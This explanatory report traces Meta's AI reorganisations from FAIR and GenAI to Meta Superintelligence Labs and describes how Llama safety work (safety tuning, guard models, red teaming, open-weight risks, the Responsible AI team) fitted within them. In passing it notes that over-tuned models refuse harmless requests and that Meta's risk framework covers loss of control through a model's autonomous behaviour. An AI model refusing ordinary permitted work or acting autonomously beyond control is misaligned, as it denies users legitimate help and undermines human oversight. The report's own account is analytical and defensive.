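# Meta's AI reorganisations, from FAIR and GenAI to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the place of Llama safety in them

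## What are FAIR, GenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and what does "Llama safety" include?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released four generations of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025. Outside developers could download the models and run them on their own machines, and Meta used them to run Meta AI, the assistant in its apps. In April 2026 the company turned to a new family, Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes the first Muse model as a reasoning model that can use tools. Three organisations inside Meta have built the Llama and Muse models.

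FAIR is Meta's long-term AI research lab. The company, then named Facebook, founded it in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, under the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, and later changed the name to Fundamental AI Research to keep the initials. Its researchers publish their work and, according to The American Bazaar, have had almost as much independence as academics. FAIR developed the first Llama and PyTorch, the software library that much of the field uses to write neural networks.

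GenAI was a product group that Meta formed in February 2023 to build generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media). It took over Llama from Llama 2 onward. In May 2025 Meta split GenAI into an AI products group and AGI Foundations, which held the Llama model teams. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Capital Brief, these two units and FAIR were Meta's three main AI teams in the weeks before the next reorganisation.

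Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the division that has held these teams since 30 June 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the memo in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced it. MSL took in "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. The new lab has kept its placeholder name, TBD Lab, short for "to be determined". Alexandr Wang, who founded the data-labelling company Scale AI, heads MSL and became Meta's "first-ever Chief AI Officer", according to the company's *Alexandr Wang* page. He still held the post when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) profiled him in October 2026.

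The table lists the units that have built Meta's language models or turned them into products. For MSL's groups, it gives the heads Wang named in an August 2025 memo. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* summarises it.

| Unit | Dates | Head | Reported to | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | 2013– | Yann LeCun to 2018; Jérôme Pesenti from 2018; later Joelle Pineau, to May 2025; Rob Fergus, alongside LeCun, in August 2025 | The technology chief, later product chief Chris Cox; Wang since June 2025 | Llama (February 2023) |
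| GenAI | February 2023–May 2025 | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Chris Cox | Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) |
| AI products group | May–June 2025 | Connor Hayes | Chris Cox | None; ran the Meta AI assistant |
| AGI Foundations | May–August 2025 | Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel | Chris Cox, then Wang | Held the Llama teams; released no new generation |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 30 June 2025– | Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg | Muse Spark (April 2026), Muse Wonder (October 2026) |
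| TBD Lab (in MSL) | June 2025– | Alexandr Wang | Led by Wang directly | Trains MSL's largest models |
| Products and Applied Research (in MSL) | August 2025– | Nat Friedman | Wang | None; puts models into products |
| MSL Infra (in MSL) | August 2025– | Aparna Ramani | Wang | None; runs the computing infrastructure |

Meta also had an Applied AI division by September 2026. dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) covers a reshuffle there.

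### How a raw model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and the model predicts what comes next at each point. The program compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the correct continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It will also continue dangerous text, such as a recipe for a poison, as fluently as harmless text.

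Post-training turns this raw model into something people can talk to. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write sample requests with good answers and the model gets more prediction training on those samples alone. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to estimate how much a person would like an answer. The training program then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version, because the assistant will otherwise learn to produce strange text that gets high scores from the reward model but that people don't like.

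Safety tuning applies the same methods to harmful requests. The sample answers are refusals or careful replies, and the people comparing answers prefer the safe one. This tuning is easy to overdo, and a model trained on too many refusals may also refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer.

Two further safeguards work from outside the model. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the user's message before it reaches the assistant, and the assistant's reply before it reaches the user, against a list of hazards. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, by hand or with automated attacks. Developers add the results to the tuning data and use them to measure how often attacks still succeed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company ran thousands of scenarios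 designed to find weaknesses in Muse Spark and tracked the share that succeeded.

### Why nobody can take back open weights

A model is hosted, or closed, when its developer keeps the file of weights on its own servers and offers access to the model. It has open weights when the developer publishes the file, so that anyone who downloads it has the model. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, or from several cloud catalogues, and run at home on two well-equipped Apple desktop computers. The announcement also directs developers to software for training the model further.

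Suppose Meta discovers a month later that such a model gives good advice on making a pathogen. Meta can delete its own download page, but other people will still have copies and can upload them again. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch. It can't see who is asking the model for what, because the questions never reach its servers. The licence gives Meta a legal claim against people who break the terms, if it can find them, but is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Safety tuning is also weak protection, because it is stored in the model's weights, which further training can change. A guard model is a separate program that the downloader can leave out.

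Meta keeps all these controls over a hosted model. It writes that it monitors live traffic to Muse Spark with automated systems so that it can deal with unexpected problems quickly. It could also add a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Some harm may already have happened by then, but Meta can stop it from continuing. With an open-weight model, nearly all of Meta's control comes before release. Whoever decides whether to release it must also guess at future developments, such as the tools people will attach to the model and the better methods they will find for drawing out its abilities.

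Meta's own rules partly account for this. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's April 2026 policy on catastrophic risk, distinguishes five settings: internal, limited and controlled deployment, closed release and open release. Controlled deployment is a trial on a set percentage of a product's users. Meta can withdraw a model from every setting except open release. Under the policy, Meta must update its published risk report if it later opens a closed model. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training because it was going to publish the weights. Three days earlier, Meta announced a more capable system in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The company wants to keep that system proprietary, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

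Meta also argues that openness helps safety, because outsiders can inspect an open model independently, which should improve how the whole field tests for risk. This seems right, but what outsiders learn from a released model mostly helps with the next one, since Meta can't fix the copies already in circulation.

### Four kinds of work under one name

"Llama safety" can refer to at least four different jobs, and nothing requires the same people to do them.

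One is tuning the model, which means shaping what it will and won't say through its training data and post-training. Until recently Meta did much of this case by case, teaching a model to refuse one sort of request and to answer another by pointing to a trusted source. Meta says this worked but was hard to scale, and that for Muse Spark it wrote its guidelines as testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them.

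Llama safety also includes building tools for developers. Meta isn't involved when a bank or a school sets up a chatbot on Llama, so it publishes guard models and security tests that the bank or school can use. Meta has released these under the name Purple Llama since December 2023. They don't change the underlying model, and developers don't have to use them.

Testing for catastrophic misuse is narrower and more formal. It measures uplift, meaning how much the model improves someone's ability to do grave harm compared with the tools they already have. Under the 2026 framework, staff and outside experts first work out threat scenarios and the abilities each would require. Testers then examine the model, typically before any safeguards are in place, to get a baseline. Once the safeguards are on, they assess the remaining danger, called residual risk. The framework covers chemical and biological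 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control isn't misuse in the ordinary sense, because the danger comes from the model's own autonomous behaviour, but Meta handles it in the same process. These tests don't cover other harms, such as dreadful advice to a teenager in distress.

That sort of failure is more a matter for product review, which Meta requires across the company before a new feature goes live. Reviewers assess the feature, with its particular users, data and screen design, for privacy, safety and legal risk. One model may be used in a dozen features that raise quite different problems.

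Because of this distinction, news reports that Meta is investing in safety and that it is cutting safety could both be true. For example, the company could double its staff on bioweapons testing in the same month that it cut back product review.

### Four degrees of say over a release

People can do safety work without having any power over a release. That power comes in degrees, and Meta's 2026 framework contains an example of each degree.

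Advising is the weakest role, because those in charge may go ahead whatever the advisers say. Outside experts who attend Meta's threat-modelling workshops have this role.

A team that supplies required evidence has somewhat more influence over a release. It can delay the release, because the rules forbid it until the team has delivered its test results or assessment. But a bad result doesn't stop the release by itself, because somebody else reads it and decides. One example of such evidence is the assessment of residual risk that Meta's rules require before deployment.

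A team can block a release if saying no halts it until the team withdraws its refusal or a superior overrules it. On paper, the company-wide launch review has this power, because it must establish before launch that a product's risks are "sufficiently mitigated".

The person with final approval must agree before anything is released, and can approve a release over other people's objections. For Meta's most advanced models, the framework gives this power to the Chief AI Officer.

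Formal power can differ from real power. If nobody has ever used a right to block a release, an outsider will have trouble telling it from a right to advise, while an adviser whom the chief executive trusts might stop a launch without any formal right to do so. Reporting lines also matter, because someone who can block a release but works for the person who approves it depends on that person for their budget and career.

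### The evidence

Meta's papers and policies are the best source for how it trained and tested a model, and outsiders can check part of that when the weights are open. But a policy establishes only what Meta committed to do. Leaked memos are better evidence of what leaders told their staff, but their writers were also trying to persuade, and Meta rarely confirms the text. Fortune (2025) asked the company to confirm Wang's August 2025 email and got no answer. Court filings are valuable because they can quote internal documents and sworn testimony, but a party's lawyers choose the passages, and an allegation in a complaint is not a finding. Press reports that rely on unnamed people vary most in reliability. Some are well supported. *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, Huang's report for The Information, relied on three such people, and the four groups that two of them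 described match those in Wang's memo. Details are less reliable, and even outlets describing the same reorganisation can disagree. Fortune counts the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the four group leaders, but ETCentric does not.

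## Why did Llama move from a research lab to a product group in 2023?

Mark Zuckerberg moved Llama out of FAIR, Meta's research lab, because he wanted language models in Meta's apps quickly, and running products had never been FAIR's job. When he and Yann LeCun founded the lab in December 2013, its stated mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all", as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. One former researcher remembered pitching projects to a manager and then doing them, whether in robotics or speech recognition. Another, William Falcon, compared the work to a professor's, but with a lot more computing power and money. Some results reached Facebook's users, for example in photo tagging and hate speech detection, but FAIR mainly produced papers, code and models for other researchers.

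In June 2022 Meta tried to bring AI closer to its products by breaking up the central organisation that ran it. Jérôme Pesenti, who had managed FAIR, the Responsible AI team and several teams that adapted AI for particular products, left the company. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a Meta post (2022) announcing the change that the central structure had helped in some areas but had made it hard to integrate AI as deeply as the company hoped, so the product groups would now own their AI systems. The teams working on advertising, recommendations and user protection moved to product engineering. Responsible AI joined Social Impact, which *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes as a group that builds tools for nonprofits that use Meta's platforms.

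FAIR went to Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses. Bosworth promised that FAIR's mission and charter would stay the same, and Zuckerberg later said that it had "operated pretty independently" and that he didn't think its leaders went to Bosworth's staff meetings. But Goldman, who calls the move a seeming demotion, reports that many researchers quit after it. FAIR was in this hardware division when it built the first Llama, while the Responsible AI team worked in another part of the company.

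### The first LLaMA

FAIR had two groups working on large language models, according to a September 2023 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which McKay summarises in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. A mostly American team released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, in 2022. A team in Paris thought a much smaller model could do as well and began work on LLaMA, as Meta then spelled it.

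In *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the Paris team argued that a smaller model trained for longer would be cheaper in the end, because running a model costs money each time it answers a question. Earlier researchers had looked for the best model they could get from a fixed training budget, which was usually a fairly large one trained on a moderate amount of text. The Paris team trained four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from publicly available data. The largest took about 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics chips. The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and it could run on a single chip.

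LeCun has since given a different account of how Meta came to build a language model. According to Windows Central, he says Zuckerberg asked him for one after the excitement over ChatGPT, and he agreed on condition that it would be open and free. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, but Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used their chips for about five months, so the work must have begun by early autumn. The first LLaMA therefore seems to have been already under way as a research project when Zuckerberg became interested, although he may well have sped it up.

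The team did little safety work on LLaMA. They ran four public tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and wrote that these were not enough to understand the risks fully. In the toxicity test, the models completed about 100,000 prompts and an automatic scorer rated each result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128 and the smallest 0.106. When the prompts asked for a polite and respectful continuation, the largest model's average rose to 0.141. It did about as well as GPT-3 on a test of stereotypes, and it answered 57% of a set of trick questions truthfully. None of the four tests measured whether LLaMA would help someone commit fraud or write malware.

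Meta also released the models without any safety tuning. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented this as a reason to share them, because other researchers could then test ways to limit bias, toxic comments and invented facts.

Meta announced Llama's release on 24 February 2023. It said that, to prevent misuse, it would use a noncommercial licence and grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the complete model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes an engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta wouldn't discuss where the leak came from. Joelle Pineau, who led its AI research, said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta told reporters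 that it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune (2023).

Researchers disagreed about how much harm would follow. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, replied that people had long warned of a wave of malicious use and that no documented cases seemed to exist. Running the raw LLaMA model also took some skill and, for the largest version, hardware that most people didn't own.

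On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg to question how Meta had decided to release LLaMA. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators granted that open models can help safety research and competition, but they wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and seemed not to have made "any meaningful risk assessment" before releasing it. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it.

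They asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June, including what risk assessments it had made before the release, whom it had consulted inside and outside the company, how it had decided, and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week. If Meta sent the senators a written answer, it doesn't seem to have become public. The senators' charge rests largely on how little Meta published about risk in the paper and its documentation, and someone may have done an assessment that stayed internal. It is unclear who approved the release.

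Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, defended it. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and that a UAE-backed research institute had since released a better model with 40 billion parameters. He did not consider the risk unacceptable. That seems a reasonable view of LLaMA itself, but it doesn't answer the senators, who wanted to know whether anyone at Meta had weighed the risk beforehand.

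### A product group for generative AI

Zuckerberg announced GenAI on 27 February, four days before the leak, so the leak did not cause Llama's move. He called GenAI a "top-level product group" that would "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI. Its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), the group was meant to get researchers' language and image models into products such as Facebook and Instagram sooner. Zuckerberg mentioned chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters, advertising formats and, in the longer term, AI personas.

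The group started with dozens of employees from teams across the company, Fortune (2023) reported. McKay adds that several came from FAIR. Researchers with longer-term projects did not join, so for the next eleven months Meta had two AI groups, FAIR under Bosworth and GenAI under Chris Cox, the product chief.

Later in 2023, The Wall Street Journal interviewed more than a dozen current and former Meta employees, whose answers suggest why the company did not leave Llama with FAIR. As *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* summarises their accounts, Meta had preferred to hire scientists rather than engineers, and had valued research above building products. Chips were scarce, and those available often went to individual researchers' pet projects. Some employees blamed LeCun, saying his lack of enthusiasm for language models had made it harder for the people building them to get resources. The company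 had also grown cautious after withdrawing two earlier models, Galactica and BlenderBot 3, over their false statements.

After ChatGPT came out, this approach looked like a disadvantage. In April 2023 Bosworth told Nikkei Asia that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending most of their time on the new AI team, and that Meta would commercialise its generative AI by December, according to Fortune (2023). Meta launched chatbots with celebrity personas that September.

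In June 2022, Meta spread its AI teams among the product groups to get AI into products. Less than nine months later, it partly reversed that change by bringing the generative AI teams together in GenAI, for the same reason. Both times, executives complained that good research took too long to reach users. Neither announcement presented the change as a way to make releases safer.

### Llama 2 and the people who left

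Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and accounts differ over who made it. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits GenAI. Goldman, writing for the same magazine a year later, credits Pineau and FAIR, and says a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over only afterwards. McKay's summary suggests they could both be partly right, because Meta dropped OPT and assigned people from both of FAIR's language-model teams to Llama 2, while moving some FAIR researchers into GenAI. Many of the same people probably worked on Llama 2, though some had changed departments. Llama 3 was more clearly GenAI's work.

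*ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, contrasts the research-only licence of the first LLaMA with that of Llama 2, which also allowed business use. The change suited a product group. Companies that built on Llama would improve it and make it more widely used, and there was little point in vetting researchers one by one for a model that any business could put in its own service. The new licence also meant that people with no interest in AI research would soon be talking to Llama, and GenAI tuned a chat version for safety; the first release had no such version.

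By then many of the first model's 14 authors had left, though counts differ. The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported in September 2023 that more than half had gone. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) reproduces the passage, and a reader there who checked LinkedIn could find only four who had left. The Wall Street Journal counted six, along with eight of OPT's 19 authors. Business Insider found that 11 of the 14 had left by May 2025.

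Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix co-founded Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models, and Marie-Anne Lachaux joined them as a founding member. Armand Joulin went to Apple. TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reports that others went to Anthropic and Cohere, which also compete with Meta in language models.

The dispute that The Information described was inside FAIR, and at least one author had left in January 2023, before GenAI existed, so these exits don't quite look like a protest against the product group. The Paris team believed that OPT was getting more than its share of computing power, and the dispute went up the chain of command without a real settlement. Antoine Bordes, who led FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before LLaMA's release, worn out by working California hours, and his departure worsened relations between the two teams.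 Pineau acknowledged "some tension" over chips and said that leaders from different parts of the business divided them up roughly once a month.

Competition between FAIR and GenAI seems to have come later. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it doesn't comment on how it allocates computing power, so the only evidence is the former employees' accounts, but they are probably right, since Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

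### Closer together in January 2024

When FAIR turned ten at the end of 2023, Meta was still arguing that it should stay near the headset business. In *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR*, Meta said that an assistant in glasses would have to understand what its wearer saw and heard, and that FAIR was the ideal team to extend language models to do this. Weeks later, the company moved FAIR to Cox's product organisation.

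Zuckerberg announced the change in a video on 18 January 2024, together with a new aim of building "full general intelligence" and a plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Kahn thought much of this was meant for the researchers Meta hoped to hire. Heath obtained Cox's note to staff and reported in *Inside Meta’s big AI reorg* that Pineau and LeCun would move from Bosworth to Cox, to whom Al-Dahle already reported. This was a narrower change than the merger of FAIR and GenAI that Kahn described. Zuckerberg told Heath that he was bringing the company's two main research labs "adjacent", that he didn't expect this to feel very different, and that Bosworth himself had suggested it.

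Cox expected more, writing that Llama would become "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI" and that new technologies would have a more streamlined route through legal, policy and brand questions. He didn't mention safety separately in the passage Heath published. But the note suggests that Meta wanted research releases and product launches to go through a more uniform process, which would have been a real change from the first LLaMA.

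The two units stayed separate in most other ways, each with its own leaders. GenAI kept Llama. According to The Decoder, LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first one. FAIR kept its long-term research and was still a distinct unit in May 2025, when Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta was splitting GenAI.

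LeCun argued in 2025 that the move was good for FAIR. He told Goldman that with a product group looking after Llama, FAIR could return to ambitious long-term work, especially on machines that learn about the world as efficiently as people and animals do. Falcon called the turn towards products a "natural evolution" after a honeymoon. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team lost its jobs in 2022, went further and said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, since industrial labs ought to work closely with product teams.

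Other former employees saw a loss of independence. One said that FAIR was "dying a slow death", and a former leader of the lab called the 2024 consolidation a "blow". They thought Meta had steadily moved resources away from open-ended research, and that the remaining research increasingly had to serve a product. One of them thought the same was happening across the industry, and that more and more researchers had to work on generative AI whether they liked it or not.

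Both sides' accounts have limits. LeCun was running FAIR when he defended it, and later left to found a company. Some of the critics had left by 2021 or 2023 and knew the later lab only from outside. But the two accounts are compatible. FAIR could still choose long-term projects, but it had lost its best-known project and probably its priority for chips.

FAIR's independence had not made the first Llama release cautious. The lab published a base model with the results of four tests for faults, and lost control of its distribution within a week. A product group had a stronger reason to make Llama's responses safe, because Meta's own users would be talking to it, but it also had products to launch. After January 2024 the leaders of FAIR and GenAI both reported to the executive responsible for Meta's products. Meta had split up its Responsible AI team by then.

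## What happened to Meta's Responsible AI team?

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of the staff to GenAI, the product group building Llama. For five and a half years the team had written tools and guidelines meant to make the company's algorithms fairer and easier to understand. Its founders had hoped it would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke the guidelines, but it probably never got that power.

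### Five people and a vague brief

The team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a group to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had built some of Facebook's first systems for matching advertisements to users, and then led Applied Machine Learning, a sister group to FAIR that put AI into products.

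*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the fullest account of the early years, based on interviews with Quiñonero Candela, other executives, and current and former employees, many of them anonymous. The group began in April 2018 as the five-person Society and AI Lab (SAIL). One member, Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in AI models. Another idea was to hide comments that expressed extreme views unless the reader chose to see them. The members planned to start by writing guidelines for product teams, and hoped SAIL would eventually become the central hub for evaluating AI projects and stopping those that didn't comply. But former employees said it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't help Facebook grow.

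In 2020 SAIL merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI. The new team was part of the company's central AI organisation and employed ethicists and social scientists as well as engineers.

### Did Facebook steer the team away from misinformation?

In late August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservative views. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg held his first meeting with Quiñonero Candela since SAIL's creation and asked what he had learned about bias in the models that moderate posts. Bias became the team's top priority, and more money and staff followed. Rachad Alao, who joined as engineering director in April 2019, told Hao that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work. Hao argues that the focus on bias suited the company because it answered the Republicans and prepared Facebook for likely laws against algorithmic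 discrimination, whereas work on misinformation or polarisation would have meant showing people less of the material that kept them on Facebook.

Facebook denied this. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had built the team because it was the right thing to do, and that several teams shared the work on misinformation. Schroepfer called the article's core narrative incorrect, though VentureBeat noted that he didn't dispute the facts in it. Yann LeCun replied on Twitter that other countries used Facebook just as much and had become less polarised. He blamed cable news and talk radio, according to The Next Web (2021).

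Facebook announced its bias-measuring tool, Fairness Flow, on 2 May 2018, almost four months before the Republican campaign, which complicates Hao's argument a little. Quartz reported that Facebook first tested the tool on an algorithm that matched job seekers with employers. So the company was already interested in bias, and it had good reason to be. The US housing department later alleged that Facebook's algorithms were inferring users' race and choosing housing advertisements accordingly. The September meeting seems to have changed the work's funding and which other problems the team could take on.

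Hao's criticism of the team's remit is better supported. Responsible AI never had a mandate to change the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Hao checked the company's list of its other projects in this area and found that no other team had one. Quiñonero Candela said his team couldn't feasibly study everything, which is fair, but Facebook was notorious for misinformation and his team had to leave that problem alone. Rumman Chowdhury, who advised companies on responsible AI, told Hao that the team's work seemed "oddly removed from Facebook as a product".

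### Tools that product teams could ignore

Fairness Flow lets engineers compare how accurately a model works for different groups of people, such as speakers with different accents. The team extended it to the people who label training data, because a model will learn their biases too. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the team, describes how they applied such methods inside a large company. The tool's guidelines list four definitions of fairness, some of which can conflict, and the choice of definition can determine whether a model is useful.

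Suppose two political groups each write 1,000 posts, and false medical claims appear in 100 of the first group's posts and 50 of the second's. A detector that catches 80% of the false posts from each group, and flags nothing else, will flag 80 posts from the first and 40 from the second. Under the team's guidelines this detector is fair, because it is equally accurate for both groups and the difference reflects what people wrote. If fairness instead means flagging equal numbers from both groups, the engineers must let through half of the 80 posts flagged from the first group.

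Staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, used roughly the second definition, according to a former researcher whose work they reviewed. The researcher told Hao that they once refused to let a medical misinformation detector go live until its makers fixed its larger effect on conservatives, and that this fix would have made it useless. Kaplan's spokesperson denied that there was a pattern of such behaviour and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. Many of the incidents Hao describes happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so they don't show policy staff directly overruling the Responsible AI team. But if the researcher is right, Facebook's policy staff had the power to block an AI model over fairness.

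The Responsible AI team could not make other teams use Fairness Flow, its tool for testing bias. In July 2020, outside civil rights auditors urged Facebook to make bias testing mandatory across the company, VentureBeat reported. Eight months later, Facebook (2021) still described Fairness Flow as "currently optional", though it encouraged teams to use it. Hao found that none of the teams working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to test for fairness, and that Facebook still tied their pay to engagement and growth.

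Facebook took some steps towards firmer rules. By June 2021, it was starting to include fairness in the goals of product teams within the AI organisation, and it aimed "to eventually require" similar goals elsewhere (Facebook, 2021). Responsible AI also offered advice on particular products and had begun to design an AI impact assessment, which it hoped would complement the existing launch reviews. Fairness was one of the standards that guided the company's privacy review, so the team may have had some indirect influence over launches through that review.

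Documentation was the other large part of the team's work. It began with model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a single model. But a post's place in someone's feed depends on many models, and the same image classifier might help to remove one post and recommend another. In February 2022 Meta explained that the team had therefore chosen to try system cards, which describe a whole system of models. By June 2023 Meta had published 22 system cards covering ranking and recommendation on Facebook and Instagram. The cards helped users understand the recommendation systems and adjust some settings, but gave the team no authority to change how those systems worked.

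Responsible AI's role in releases was therefore advisory. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021, and Meta may have given Responsible AI more authority later, but there seems to be no public record of the team blocking a launch.

### The separate Responsible Innovation team

Meta also had a separate Responsible Innovation team, which it disbanded in September 2022. Responsible AI mostly measured and documented machine-learning systems, while Responsible Innovation examined what harm a planned product might do, whether or not it used AI. It held workshops and office hours where product teams could think through risks early. For example, it advised Facebook Dating against letting users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer, citing The Wall Street Journal. The team had about 20 engineers, ethicists and others, according to CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative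 Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*.

Fortune (2022) presented the closure as part of Meta's cost-cutting. A Meta spokesperson said the company remained committed to the team's goals but could use its resources better in teams focused on specific issues, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022). Meta said most members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company, though it didn't guarantee them jobs. It gave a similar assurance about the Responsible AI team fourteen months later.

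### The split in November 2023

By then Responsible AI had changed a good deal. Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, and Alao went to Google. The June 2022 reorganisation moved the team to Social Impact, further from the main products. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta laid off some of the team's members in 2023, before the final split.

The people who remained were turning to language models. In September 2023 the team's head, Cristian Canton Ferrer, gave a talk about Llama 2 at a summer school in Italy. In his slides, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI* (Canton, 2023), he covered the model's safety tuning and argued for red teaming because benchmarks "do not tell the whole story". According to an undated TWYN biography, *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, he had recently taken on all aspects of responsible AI for generative systems. He was therefore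 involved in Llama safety before most of his staff joined GenAI.

In mid-November, The Information reported from an internal post that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team. Most of the staff would move to GenAI and others to the unit that runs Meta's AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company and that the change would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) describes the split as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI.

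Canton kept his title after the split. UPF's 2024 biography, *Canton Ferrer, Cristian*, calls him head of Meta's Responsible AI organisation, as does ELLIS Unimore's notice for a talk he gave in January 2025, *Seminar from Cristian Canton Ferrer*. In June 2025 he moved to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national supercomputing centre, according to the centre's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025). So Meta was still using the Responsible AI name for something, although it is unclear how many people worked under him or where he reported.

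Alao returned from Google to run engineering for a new organisation, Generative AI Trust and Safety, which worked on making Meta's foundation models, including Llama, safe, according to AI Council's *Rachad Alao*. The product side went to Ella Irwin, a former head of trust and safety at X (previously Twitter). Credo AI's *Ella Irwin* lists her in 2024 as product leader for generative AI safety. The Org's *Ella Irwin* later calls her Head of AI Trust at Meta Superintelligence Labs and dates the job from July 2024. The labs didn't exist until 2025, so July 2024 is presumably when she joined Meta. It is less clear who led this work in the first months after the split.

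Some of the old team stayed together under new names. One research scientist gives the sequence as Responsible AI, then GenAI Trust, then Meta Superintelligence Labs Trust. These people seem to have continued their research on model safety in a different department, so "disbanded" is too strong for them.

### Should safety staff work inside the product group?

One advantage of moving safety staff into a product group is that they can change the product. Bosworth had made this case for AI teams in general in the 2022 Meta post, where he wrote that the "last mile" can be too far for product teams to cover. Responsible AI had this problem, since many of SAIL's early ideas never reached a product. The argument is stronger for a language model, because much of its safety depends on choices made during training. Safety staff on the training team can write the safety-tuning examples themselves,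 rather than only recommend more tuning after seeing the finished model. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers would also understand each other's goals and limits better.

The objection is that people inside a product group check their own boss's work. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, had to release Llama and the Meta AI assistant quickly. The staff who joined from Responsible AI now depended on his group for promotions, computing power and time to test. If they thought a model needed another month of work, they had to persuade people who would miss a deadline because of it. Social Impact wasn't responsible for launching Llama, so its managers had less reason to object to a delay.

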